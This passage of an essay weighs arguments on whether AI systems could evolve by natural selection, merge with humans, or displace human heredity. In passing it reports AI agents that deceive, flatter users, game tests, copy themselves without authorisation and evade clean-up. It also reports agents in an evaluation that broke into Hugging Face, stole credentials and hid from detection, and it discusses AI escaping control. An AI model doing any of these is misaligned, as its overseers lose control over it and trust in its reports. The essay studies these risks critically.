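| Person with a smartphone | None | Patchy | None by the person |
| Firm run by AI agents | The firm, if it founds copies of itself | Copied software, records and routines | None by the staff |
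| Family with an inherited AI | The human–AI pair, while the copying continues | Genes and the parents' AI | By the humans; by the AI only if nobody can copy it elsewhere |

Smartphones already affect health, travel and the choice of a partner, and Rainey points out that parents often hand them down with their apps and information still on them. But children can replace what they are given. Suppose half of all households use assistant A and half use assistant B, and those with A raise 10% more children. If every child keeps the parents' assistant, A's share reaches 72% after ten generations. If only one child in ten keeps it and the rest choose A or B with equal probability, A's share never passes 50.3%. Real children copy their friends or buy what is on sale, so an assistant succeeds by attracting users of any age, and the number of children those users raise hardly matters.

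Whether a phone has become part of its owner's mind is a separate question from whether the two evolve as one individual. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, ranks human–AI relations on five levels, from tool use to a shared system that maintains and revises memories of events. A navigation app can become indispensable and still be an external aid, and Shi finds no established case of the top level. Even if a person and an AI reached it, the person's children might not inherit the AI. Conversely, many biological collectives evolve as units without having one mind.

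Firms vary and compete, but they seldom produce offspring. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, attributes this to the cost of training people and transferring an organisation's structure. AI agents could lower that cost. A successful firm could copy its agents, including everything they had learned about running it, and hire new people for the remaining work. The new firms would resemble the parent, and those that earned more could be copied more often. Schönfeldt describes the analysis as preliminary, but it offers a plausible way for firms to evolve by natural selection.

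The human staff would not become parts of the new individual, however. They have children outside the firm, the children don't automatically join it, and an employee who leaves can still have a family. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey expects such firms to select and retain people who comply with AI-run routines. This could be unpleasant for them, but an employer's selection of staff need not affect how many children anyone has. Restaurant chains already copy a detailed manual into each new branch without the cooks becoming parts of a larger individual. The AI agents aren't tied to the firm either if copies of them can work elsewhere, and in this respect the firm resembles a slime mould body.

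Suppose the children in one family have a heart condition that is fatal without an implant, and the implant works only with an AI that has adapted to their parents' bodies over many years. A clinic copies that AI for each child at birth. If many families live like this, each with its own version of the AI, then human–AI pairs reproduce, differ from one another and resemble their parent pairs. The humans can no longer reproduce alone, in the sense that without the AI, no child would live long enough to have children.

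The AI may still be able to spread independently of the family. If the clinic can sell copies to strangers, a version can spread by suiting many buyers, whether or not it is best for the family it came from. Similarly, symbionts that can infect new hosts can spread without serving their current host's interests. The case fails the test of independence on the AI's side until something confines each version to its family, such as a technical lock or its working on nobody else.

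Needing AI to survive wouldn't be enough to make humans and AI one evolving individual. A child with type 1 diabetes can't live without insulin, but the insulin comes from a factory, and families don't pass down different versions of it. Selection therefore has no inherited combination of child and insulin to act on.

### Dependence is not shared reproduction

The most serious objection to Rainey and Hochberg is that people can depend completely on a tool without reproducing together with it. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey considered a version of this objection, that people also depend on hammers, improve them and pass on their designs. Rainey replied that a hammer barely responds to its user, while AI learns and reacts in real time, so dependence on AI could deepen quickly and align the reproductive interests of humans and AI.

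That explains why dependence might grow fast, but not why the combination of human and AI would become hereditary. If each generation gets its AI from a company, children won't inherit it from their parents, however responsive it is.

The 2026 article gives a better answer. It accepts the objection for beaver dams and ordinary tools, which may outlast their makers but usually remain part of the surroundings in which the next generation grows up. AI would differ if children reliably received it from their own parents as part of their development. This is the right condition. The remaining disagreement is more practical and concerns whether a rule of passing AI from parent to child would ever arise and last.

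Rainey's own view of human groups gives a reason to doubt that humans and AI could become one individual. In the 2023 paper, Rainey dismisses the idea that human groups could become individuals like beehives, partly because this would require draconian rules imposed from outside, which members would gain by breaking. Parents would have a similar motive to break a law requiring AI to be inherited. Their own AI might be 25 years old by the time a child needed one, and a newer system would probably serve the child better. The law could let families update the software and hand down only their personal records. But then most of the AI's abilities would come from its manufacturer and differ little between households, so selection would have little variation to act on. Rainey also doubts that the inherited information could ever be free of outside influence, and worries that governments or religious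 groups would use it to steer behaviour.

Rainey's claims have become more cautious since the 2023 paper, which called transitions between humans and AI likely. According to *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's statement on the newer article, the article doesn't predict a transition but aims to set out how people could recognise one. The concern is that a part that began as a tool may still look like one after its role has changed. Signs of a real change would include children receiving AI systems that differ according to what their parents had, and being unable to do without those systems or swap them for others. The hours people spend with AI are weak evidence of either.

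### The place of humans in the combination

The idea's two proponents describe the result of such a transition differently. Hochberg, in the institute's 2025 statement, calls it "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many earlier transitions the parts lost some autonomy and more complex and stable forms of life emerged. Rainey, in a 2026 article, puts more weight on what happened to the parts, arguing that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

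These views are compatible, since a stable whole can contain parts that have lost nearly everything. Rainey's point matters more for people deciding whether to welcome the change, because few would choose the position of mitochondria, even though mitochondria are very numerous and have lasted about two billion years.

Both biologists think human choices could affect the outcome. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that they want people to study past transitions to steer this one and keep human agency. According to heise's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*, a news report on the article, it is unclear whether existing tools can do this at the pace of AI development.

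The mitochondrion is a poor guide to how quickly people could lose control to AI. It became subordinate to its host cell as the two reproduced together over an immense number of generations. People could lose control over important decisions to AI within one generation, with no change in how anyone has children. The case for worrying about that rests on how people and institutions use AI and doesn't depend on how the complex cell evolved.

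## Whether natural selection acts on AI systems

AI systems could also evolve as a population of their own, without merging with people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition would cause this, because companies and militaries will copy the AI systems that help them beat their rivals and abandon the rest. Hendrycks concluded that, since natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, the most influential systems will probably pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

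In one of the paper's examples, a company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal, so it will usually earn more. Other companies will then copy it, even if none of them wanted a market full of law-breaking agents.

Hendrycks expected such changes to come quickly, because selection works by generations and several generations of AI could pass within minutes. The speed depends on what people are copying. In the earlier example of compound growth, a variant with a 10% advantage took 73 generations to go from one in a thousand to a majority. That would take about 18 years if a company replaced its main model every three months, but 73 minutes if a program rewrote a prompt (the written instructions a model receives) once a minute.

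### Breeders and ecosystems

The paper by Müller and colleagues, published in PNAS in April 2026, is more specific about what would evolve. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. A component can be much smaller than a whole model, such as a prompt or an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves).

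Such evolution could happen in two ways. In what they call a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which variants reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody chooses the criterion, and the variants that happen to be good at lasting and spreading become common.

Breeding is already routine in AI research. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the PNAS paper, mentions Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, two programs that improve prompts through repeated variation and selection. Another, AutoML-Zero, evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, and these rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

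The classic example of a digital ecosystem is Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. Small programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processor time. Ray gave them no goal. Parasites evolved that saved memory by leaving out the copying instructions and using a neighbour's instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Some programs began to cooperate, and cheats invaded them.

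Tierra is good evidence that selection among self-copying programs can produce cheating, even when the programs have no intelligence and their designer has no bad intentions. It is weaker evidence about today's AI, because Ray's programs could copy themselves from the start and ran in a virtual environment built for that purpose.

### Borrowing instead of waiting for mutations

Müller and colleagues argue that AI could evolve much faster than organisms, partly because it can acquire components that already work. A bacterium, for example, can pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance that evolved in a quite different lineage, so its own lineage doesn't have to wait for the right mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary republished from The Conversation, explains how a language model might do something similar by predicting which function it needs and finding existing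 code for it.

Borrowing software could save a system time in acquiring a new ability. Suppose the ability requires three changes that are useless separately, and each arises independently in one copy in a thousand. Only one copy in a billion will have all three by chance, but a system that can find finished software containing all three can acquire them in a single step.

AI systems could also pass on what they learn, since each copy of a model starts with the trained weights. Luc Steels, the AI researcher among the paper's three authors, calls the potential speed "deeply alarming" in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

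This is a good argument that AI could change fast, but it weakens the comparison with natural selection. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that lines of descent become tangled when improvements pass freely between lineages, which makes it harder to say which variant left more offspring. Planned changes can also be large, while biological evolution mostly proceeds in small steps. If an AI system designs its own successors, its goals and foresight may explain their traits better than selection does.

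### Danger before human-level intelligence

A system doesn't have to be smarter than its victims to harm them. Müller and colleagues' favourite example is the rabies virus, which has no brain but changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. They also think a fairly simple system could exploit some human weaknesses, and mention that current language models can already take advantage of the human desire for affection and attention.

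A self-copying AI could also harm people without being hostile to them. Cyanobacteria released oxygen through photosynthesis and made much of the planet inhospitable to the organisms already living there. An AI could similarly divert resources that people need to survive because it depends on some of the same ones.

These examples do show that high intelligence isn't necessary. But the rabies virus evolved its effects on mammals over an enormous number of generations in the wild, and AI systems have no comparable history. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry makes this objection to the PNAS paper's question of whether AI is approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry notes that the ancestors of the virus that causes COVID-19 had evolved under natural selection in the wild for an immense time, while people have controlled the evolution of AI from the beginning. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry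 answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that they meant instead that experts already knew how such viruses reach people, and that stricter rules could have made this less likely.

### Domesticated and feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development in a competitive market meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but they deny that selfish AI follows from this.

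Boudry and Friederich's main example is the dog. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others, so dogs meet the conditions for selection. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection, saying it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve.

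They call a population domesticated if people decide which animals breed, and feral if the animals have escaped and choose their own mates. House cats are somewhere in between, since most of them choose their own mates. By this definition AI systems are domesticated, because people still decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, because an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible while keeping full control of their reproduction.

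The history of domestication doesn't fit this definition neatly. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from a wider range of relationships than human control, and that no earlier definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. So even among animals, a tame population isn't proof that people controlled its breeding.

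### What the breeder's equation predicts

Animal and plant breeders have a simple formula for how much a trait will change in one generation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

The selection differential, $S$, is the difference between a trait's average among the parents and its average in the whole population. Heritability, $h^2$, is the share of that difference that reappears in the parents' offspring. The response, $R$, is the resulting change in the population's average.

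Suppose a kennel scores its dogs for tameness from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. The breeder lets only the tamest dogs breed, and these average 62, so $S$ is 12. Part of their tameness came from a good upbringing, which their puppies don't inherit. If $h^2$ is 0.25, then $R$ is $0.25 \times 12 = 3$, and the puppies will average 53. If $S$ and $h^2$ stay the same, the average will reach 80 after ten generations.

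Now suppose the original dogs escape to an island where bold, wary animals survive best. The ones that live to breed have an average tameness of 38, so $S$ is −12. Heritability is still 0.25, so the next generation averages 47, again a change of three points but in the opposite direction.

Heritability is the same in the kennel and on the island, so the direction in which the dogs change depends on the sign of $S$, which is set by the breeder in the kennel and by the conditions for survival on the island. This supports Boudry and Friederich's objection that showing AI systems vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of copies isn't enough to show that they will become selfish. Hendrycks can still argue that competition between companies will push $S$ in a bad direction.

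Unlike a dog's offspring, exact copies of a model inherit everything that the weights determine, so heritability is effectively 1. If a developer has ten versions of a model with an average score of 50 and copies only the best, which scores 62, the average rises to 62 in one round. But because the copies are identical, $S$ is zero in the next round, and progress stops until someone makes new variants. The supply of useful variants could therefore be the main limit on AI evolution, which is why ready-made components matter so much to the argument about speed.

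### Traits nobody intended

Breeders can also change traits they aren't selecting for, because organisms inherit some traits together. If a breeder selects for trait A, the response in another trait, B, is

$$R_B = b R_A,$$

where $b$ is the average change in the inherited part of B that goes with each point of inherited change in A. Suppose a company keeps the versions of a chatbot that users rate highest. Ratings rise by 3 points each round, and each point comes with half a point of extra flattery. Flattery then rises by 1.5 points each round without anyone having selected for it.

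Selection for one trait can also make another worse. *The Genetic Origin of Uneven Cognitive Profiles in Heritable Neurodevelopmental Conditions* describes an experiment in which five lineages of simulated neural networks began with the same performance on five kinds of task. After 20 generations of selection, the networks did better on the tasks they were selected for and sometimes worse on the others.

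Müller and colleagues have a similar worry about control. Farmers selected for traits such as sweeter beets and higher milk yield, which had little to do with whether people could control the plant or animal, so $b$ is about zero for those traits. AI developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that gives people most of their control over other species. If greater ability makes an AI system harder to control, $b$ is negative, and developers will lose some control with each improvement.

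Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades and now far outplay the best grandmasters, yet they are no harder to control. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that every gain in ability reduces control. But a chess program can only choose moves. An AI agent that writes software and deals with people has many more ways to get around its overseers, so the value of $b$ for chess programs is weak evidence of its value for agents.

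Developers can also select for controllability directly, by testing for it and retraining models that fail. Müller and colleagues object in their reply that such tests examine outward behaviour and can miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks will miss the problem 99% of the time. But if customers give the model ten million tasks a day, it will happen about ten times a day.

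In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged animals by their outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That's true, but such breeding sometimes went wrong. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

#### What customers select for

Others besides the companies that make AI models also select among them. Müller and colleagues argue that a developer may select for obedience, but social media platforms may then favour whatever holds users' attention, criminals may favour skill at attacking computers, and markets may reward an early release over a safe one. When anyone can download and alter a model's weights, many such selectors act without central control.

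Boudry doesn't think this amounts to blind selection. Thousands of people with different tastes bred dogs and produced great variety. Similarly, having many selectors with different aims should make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish in the same way. If some companies breed AI to be addictive, the harm comes from their pursuit of profit, as it did with cigarettes.

But cigarettes illustrate the problem that Müller and colleagues describe. Few smokers wanted to become addicted, yet they kept buying the addictive cigarettes. An AI system that makes its mistakes look like successes could keep its customers for longer than an honest one, even if every customer would prefer honesty. This also limits another of Boudry's points, that a deployed language model gains no offspring by deceiving people. If deception keeps customers, the developer may keep selling the model and build the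 next version from it.

Markets don't always reward harmful traits. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines competed for passengers who cared about safety, and regulators raised standards. Security failures that came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. A chatbot's failures can be harder to notice than a plane crash, though, because users may never find out that it misled them. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many uses and it is difficult to understand how it works.

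Commercial selection gives us good reason to expect flattery, addictive design and well-hidden mistakes, but less reason to expect a general drive for power, which would spread only if it made a product more useful or harder to withdraw.

A commenter on Boudry's essay raised a more serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commenter said that the agents stole credentials and set up a swarm of short-lived computing environments to avoid detection, and that this amounted to self-preservation and replication. OpenAI didn't want this behaviour, so it's hard to say that AI systems simply have the traits their breeders choose. But the incident isn't evidence of feral evolution either, since nothing suggests that the agents descended from earlier agents that had spread by breaking into computers.

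### Testing the conditions on three kinds of software

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, so they don't distinguish a harmless product line from a dangerous population. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a more detailed check. They would ask of any AI system:

- Can it start new copies of itself?
- Do its prompts, memories, code or other features persist from one copy to the next?
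- Can something alter those features?
- Do rewards, sales or survival favour some versions over others?
- Can it reach the outside world, for example through a web browser, rented computers or a robot?

Commercial AI models differ from one another, customers keep some and drop others, and a new model often shares data and methods with the one it replaces. Open Forum concludes that modern AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution. They do, but heredity is weak, because a company whose model fails can borrow a rival's methods, and its next model may then resemble the rival's more than its own predecessor. Few companies make leading models, so a lawsuit or a lucky discovery may affect which lineages survive as much as the models' own traits do. People make the copies, and customers can select only for qualities they notice.

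The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of AI agents that write software. It picks one, has a language model produce an altered version, and tests the new agent on programming problems. Agents that do well are more likely to become parents. The process clearly has variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. Because the agents' task is programming, they can also become better at altering agents.

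Müller and colleagues consider this a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry objects that humans chose the direction of selection when they chose the tests, which are fixing software bugs and solving coding exercises. This seems right as long as the tests measure what their designers wanted, but an agent that found a way to pass without solving the problems would also leave offspring.

A computer worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Once it is released, its author no longer controls its reproduction, which makes it the most feral of these programs. But Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without variation. If a worm also makes exact copies, selection can't act on them because they don't differ. Some malicious programs do alter their code to avoid antivirus software. If each copy gets a new random disguise, however, a copy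 that escapes detection can't pass its disguise on. Most improvements still come from people who write new versions.

The ecosystem scenario requires free reproduction and inherited variation in the same system. The worm reproduces freely but hardly evolves, and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves under close human control. Rana and Singh's last question also matters, because a population that can't escape a sealed test environment can't compete with people for resources.

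### What happens if AI escapes control

In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation. They agree that this ability didn't come from evolution, but warn that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

Attempts to remove such a population could make it harder to remove. Suppose one copy in 10,000 is evasive, and each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. The survivors then multiply back to the original number, with each new copy resembling its parent. The ratio of evasive to ordinary copies grows fiftyfold with every clean-up, so after three, about 93% of the population is evasive. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in much the same way. This is why the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's statement calls for complete human control over the reproduction of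 AI.

Boudry accepts this reasoning and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but doubts that an escape would lead to catastrophe. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been in an arms race for decades, and neither has won permanently. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry expects that well-behaved AI systems would help hunt down the feral ones.

The record of parasites is only moderately reassuring, because most of the hosts and parasites in it had evolved together. Newcomers have sometimes done much more harm. Boudry mentions that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but argues that those animals had no equally intelligent allies, while humans would have domesticated AI on their side. His argument depends on the domesticated systems being capable and reliable enough, and Müller and colleagues doubt their reliability.

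The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much to do before the danger is clear. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry thinks the principle tends to ignore the harm of going without a technology, as when excessive caution about nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. His objection is a reason to be careful about restricting useful AI in general. It is a much weaker reason to oppose a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would give up few benefits, or Rana and Singh's proposal that developers of high-impact agents record which versions descend from which.

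The PNAS paper also suggests that evolvable AI could be a new major transition. AI systems are becoming more complex, developers have new ways to combine and pass on what models have learned, and teams of agents increasingly work as units. Open Forum replies that similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they aren't yet evidence of a major transition. Müller and colleagues themselves acknowledge two gaps: people still maintain the systems, and deployment rules still limit how freely they can evolve.

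## How one hereditary material can displace another

People still build, power and repair the computers that AI systems run on. Some writers expect this dependence to end, and they cite a precedent from the beginning of life. Graham Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, argued in a 1982 book that the first organisms contained no DNA or RNA. He proposed that they had a simpler hereditary material, which was eventually displaced by a substance they made for other purposes. He called this genetic takeover.

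Cairns-Smith started from a puzzle about present-day cells. Proteins copy DNA, DNA carries the instructions for making proteins, and nearly every small molecule in the cell helps to make the others. If no part works without the rest, it is hard to see how natural selection could have assembled such a system gradually. The parts are also hard to produce. According to *Seven clues to the origin of life* (Cairns-Smith, 1985), a popular version of the theory, it takes about 18 chemical steps to make a single nucleotide, the unit of DNA and RNA.

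A stone arch poses the same puzzle, since it falls if any stone is missing. Masons solve it by resting the stones on scaffolding, which they remove at the end. Cairns-Smith proposed that an earlier kind of organism served as the scaffolding for ours. He used a rope to explain how a line of descent could survive a change of hereditary material. No fibre runs the whole length of a rope, so one end can be hemp and the other sisal, as long as the sisal fibres start before the hemp ones run out.

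### The steps and their conditions

Cairns-Smith proposed that the first hereditary material was clay, which is made of tiny crystals that grow from water containing dissolved rock. He offered the details "simply as a mental exercise", but each step has conditions that we can apply to other cases.

1. **Organisms based on the first material evolve.** The material has to form without help from living things and copy some pattern in its own structure, and the pattern has to affect how well it spreads. Cairns-Smith imagined clay crystals growing inside sandstone. Crystals of one shape clog the pores, cut off their own supply of water and stop growing. Spindlier crystals let the water through, fill the rock and shed fragments that start growing in other rocks.
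2. **They make a second material as a by-product.** It has to be useful immediately for something other than heredity, because selection can't favour a molecule for what it will do later. Clay organisms that used sunlight to make oxalic acid, for example, might have grown better because the acid keeps aluminium dissolved. Chains resembling RNA might first have been a building material.
3. **The second material begins to carry heritable information.** The order of the units in a chain has to pass to new chains, and it has to make some difference to the whole organism, perhaps by determining how the chain folds.
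4. **It takes over more functions.** Every intermediate organism, part clay and part organic, has to survive and reproduce. The new material also needs some advantage. Cairns-Smith thought that organic molecules won because their atoms hold together more firmly, which allows much smaller machinery that doesn't dissolve in water.
5. **The first material becomes dispensable and disappears.** By now the second has to direct everything needed for its own copying, including the manufacture of its parts. A single vital function that only clay could perform would be enough to keep the clay.

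No step in this sequence translates the old information into the new material. Tim Tyler's essay *Genetic Takeover* compares the first material to a booster rocket, which a spacecraft needs to leave the atmosphere and then drops. Tyler adds that some information can still carry over indirectly, because each new part has to do roughly the job of the part it replaces. If a layer of clay shielded an organism from ultraviolet light, an organic layer that replaced it would have to do the same.

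### Clay is a conjecture

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry rejected the idea of clay genes in their 1995 book. *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of what popular science writers have said about the theory, reproduces their reasons. A good scaffold must stand on its own and bear the weight of the arch, and they saw no strong evidence that clay could do either. Nobody had convincingly demonstrated heredity in clay, and even if clay could evolve, it might never have become complex enough to make RNA.

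Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues (2007), in *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis*, looked for heredity in crystals of potassium hydrogen phthalate, which are easier to study than clay. These crystals contain screw dislocations, columns in which the layers are slightly out of line. Cairns-Smith had suggested that a pattern of these columns could store information, like the holes in a punch card. The team split "mother" crystals, let the pieces grow and mapped the dislocations in the "daughters".

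The daughter crystals inherited their mothers' patterns, but they typically had at least as many new dislocations as inherited ones, according to *The idea that life began as clay crystals is 50 years old*, a news article on the theory. At that rate, the original pattern accounts for at most half of a daughter's dislocations, a quarter of a granddaughter's and about 3% after five generations, so selection can't do much with it.

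It is unclear whether clay copies its defects better or worse than phthalate does. The review *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life* mentions one set of results that seemed to support Cairns-Smith's scenario, but attempts to replicate them failed. So takeover is a coherent mechanism, but its original example is still a conjecture.

### RNA gave way only in part

The change from RNA to DNA has much better support. Living things can make the units of DNA from scratch only by modifying the units of RNA, as Lundin, Berggren and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Origin and Evolution of Ribonucleotide Reduction*. This suggests that RNA's units came first. Poole, Horinouchi and colleagues (2014), in *The Case for an Early Biological Origin of DNA*, point to other likely relics of a time when RNA did more of the cell's work. The ribosome, the structure that builds proteins, has RNA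 at its working core in all known life.

These relics are better evidence that RNA once carried out the cell's chemistry than that it stored the cell's genes. *The Place of RNA in the Origin and Early Evolution* objects that no known cell has an RNA chromosome, and argues that DNA must have followed soon after the first RNA catalysts to preserve them. Some viruses store their genes in RNA, so it is possible for RNA to serve as genetic material. But the usual account, in which RNA was the first genetic material and DNA replaced it, is still an inference.

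Biologists also disagree about when DNA arrived. Bacteria copy their DNA with enzymes unrelated to those that archaea and eukaryotes use. According to Poole and colleagues, DNA may have taken over twice, after the lineages had separated, or once, with one lineage later replacing its copying enzymes. The biologist Patrick Forterre has suggested that DNA arose in viruses, where it protected their genes from the defences of infected cells, and that cells acquired it from viruses. If he is right, DNA, the best example of a takeover, did not begin as a by-product of the organisms it changed.

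In *The emergence of DNA in the RNA world*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2015) used a computer simulation to test whether such a takeover could work. The simulated primitive cells had an RNA chromosome and several working RNA molecules. The team added a gene for an RNA enzyme that turned RNA's units into DNA's. They assumed that DNA was a better template for copying than RNA, 100 times less likely to break and ten times less prone to copying errors.

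Despite these advantages, DNA prevailed only after the team made RNA a worse template. Before that change, when the team switched on a highly active enzyme in every cell at once, the enzyme used up the units that cells needed for their working RNA, and the whole population collapsed. With an enzyme 25 times less active, DNA and RNA chromosomes coexisted for a long time, but then cells without the enzyme began to spread again because they had no such shortage.

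In a later version of the model with a larger genome, the cells could no longer do without DNA, partly because RNA copying makes more errors. Suppose RNA copying gets one unit in 100 wrong and DNA copying one in 1,000. The chance of copying a 100-unit gene perfectly is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, for RNA and $0.999^{100}$, or 90%, for DNA. For 1,000 units the chances are about 0.004% and 37%, so an organism whose genome has grown under DNA can't easily go back to RNA.

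The simulation is a good counterexample to the idea that a better hereditary material is bound to displace a worse one. It can't show what happened on the early Earth, though, because the team chose the advantages DNA would have.

RNA also still carries copies of genes to the ribosome and helps to build every protein, so it mainly lost long-term storage. Anyone who uses genetic takeover to predict the fate of predecessors therefore has to choose between a conjectural precedent, in which the predecessor vanished, and a better-supported one, in which it still works in every living cell. Neither shows how fast a replacement happens, because nobody knows how long either change took.

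### From Butler to Moravec

The idea that machines might succeed people is much older than Cairns-Smith's theory. Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* dates the idea of machines that both reproduce and evolve to the 1860s. In 1863 the English author Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that we "are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected the machines to treat people kindly as long as they needed people to repair and reproduce them. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, imagined a learning machine that made slightly varied copies of itself. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, rebellious robots besiege their factory but will die out unless they obtain the written formula for making more robots.

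Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, connected this tradition to genetic takeover. Dawkins had briefly raised the possibility in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), but Moravec built an argument on it, first in a 1987 conference talk and then in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. The published talk, Moravec (1989), *Human Culture*, has the subtitle "A Genetic Takeover Underway". The argument has four premises:

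1. Culture is a second hereditary system. People depend on a large body of knowledge that passes between generations outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers.
2. Machines do a growing share of the work of maintaining and extending this culture.
3. Machines will eventually know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.
4. Culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next without any human biology.

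At that point, Moravec wrote, the new takeover "will be complete" and our DNA "will find itself out of a job". His premises imply that culture could continue without DNA, but not that DNA would disappear. Clay would have disappeared because organic genes took over its functions inside the same organisms. But human genes build humans, who could go on having children whether or not the machines needed them. To conclude that independent machines would end humanity, Moravec needs another premise, such as that the machines would take the land and energy that people live on.

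Moravec also derived the dates without using the comparison with early life. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, starts with the retina, which sends the brain about a million results ten times a second. A computer needed at least 100 instructions to produce each result, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. Moravec multiplied this by 10,000 to get 10 trillion for the whole brain, which was 10,000 times the power of the fastest commercial supercomputer of the day. Computing power per dollar was growing a thousandfold every 20 years. At that rate, supercomputers would match the brain in about 27 years and desktop computers in 40.

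This is an inside view, and its strength doesn't depend on the analogy with clay genes. Its record is mixed. Moravec expected versatile, affordable robots by about 2000 and "superb intellectual capabilities" for sale by about 2030. The robots are long overdue, but the second forecast looks good as of late 2026.

### Upgrades and takeovers

Some replacements modify what was already there, while others bring in something with different ancestors. Tyler, in *Memetic Takeover*, illustrates the difference with writing tools. The fountain pen was partly a modification of the quill, so it was an upgrade. The typewriter owed very little to pens and descended from other machines, so it was a takeover. ("Memetic" comes from "meme", Dawkins's word for a piece of culture that people copy.)

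By this standard, DNA was closer to an upgrade of RNA, since its units are modified RNA units and each material can serve as a template for copying the other. A change from clay to RNA would have been a takeover. Computer hardware is also a takeover, because it doesn't descend from brains. But language models learn from what people have written, so much of human culture passes into them directly, whereas no information could have passed from clay to RNA. This should reassure someone whose main concern is the survival of human knowledge, but not someone who wants humans themselves to survive.

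Tyler also compares today's combination of people and computers to the horse and cart, a stage in which half of the vehicle was still an animal. The comparison suggests that people will decline as horses did, but horses declined because people bred them for work and bred fewer once engines did the work better. Nobody breeds humans for their usefulness to culture, so becoming less useful wouldn't reduce their numbers in the same way, though it could still leave them poorer or less powerful.

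A second essay, *Types of takeover*, distinguishes new hereditary material that arises inside the old organisms, as in Cairns-Smith's theory, from material that arises in separate bodies, and predicts more conflict in the second case. This seems right, because while organic genes were still inside a clay organism, any that ruined it would have perished too. An AI system runs on a computer that can outlast its user, so its survival does not depend on the user's in the same way.

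### How far machines have got by 2026

Culture easily met the condition of carrying heritable information long before there were computers, but the carrier has changed. Unlike a book, which has no effect until somebody reads it, an AI model can act on the knowledge it stores, for example by writing a program. Moravec's second premise, that machines do a growing share of culture's work, is plainly true.

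The third premise is still false. An AI system that copies itself without permission is only copying a file onto a computer that people built. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020), full reproduction also includes collecting and processing raw materials, making every component and assembling a working copy of the machine. No single machine has to do all of this, because a large group of machines could together build a copy of each member. Taylor and Dorin see no obvious reason in principle why this couldn't work.

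No such group exists in late 2026. People still work in the mines, chip factories and power stations that AI depends on, and they repair what breaks. They also own the data centres, decide whether to pay for new ones and can refuse permission to build them. AI systems can take on much of the design and planning and still depend on people for the rest.

The growing share of work that machines do is a poor guide to how close they are to independence. Suppose an industry needs 1,000 kinds of task to reproduce itself, and machines can do 990 of them. If people stopped doing the other ten, the machines would eventually wear out and not be replaced. Machines depend on people until they can do every necessary task, so they could become independent quite suddenly, after a long period in which people had seemed indispensable.

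Culture has not displaced human genes so far either. Tyler himself describes how farming increased the number of people, and with it the amount of culture. The world's population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion now, so over eight times as many people carry human genes. Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution?* raises a different question, because culture could become the main influence on human evolution while every child still inherited a full set of genes.

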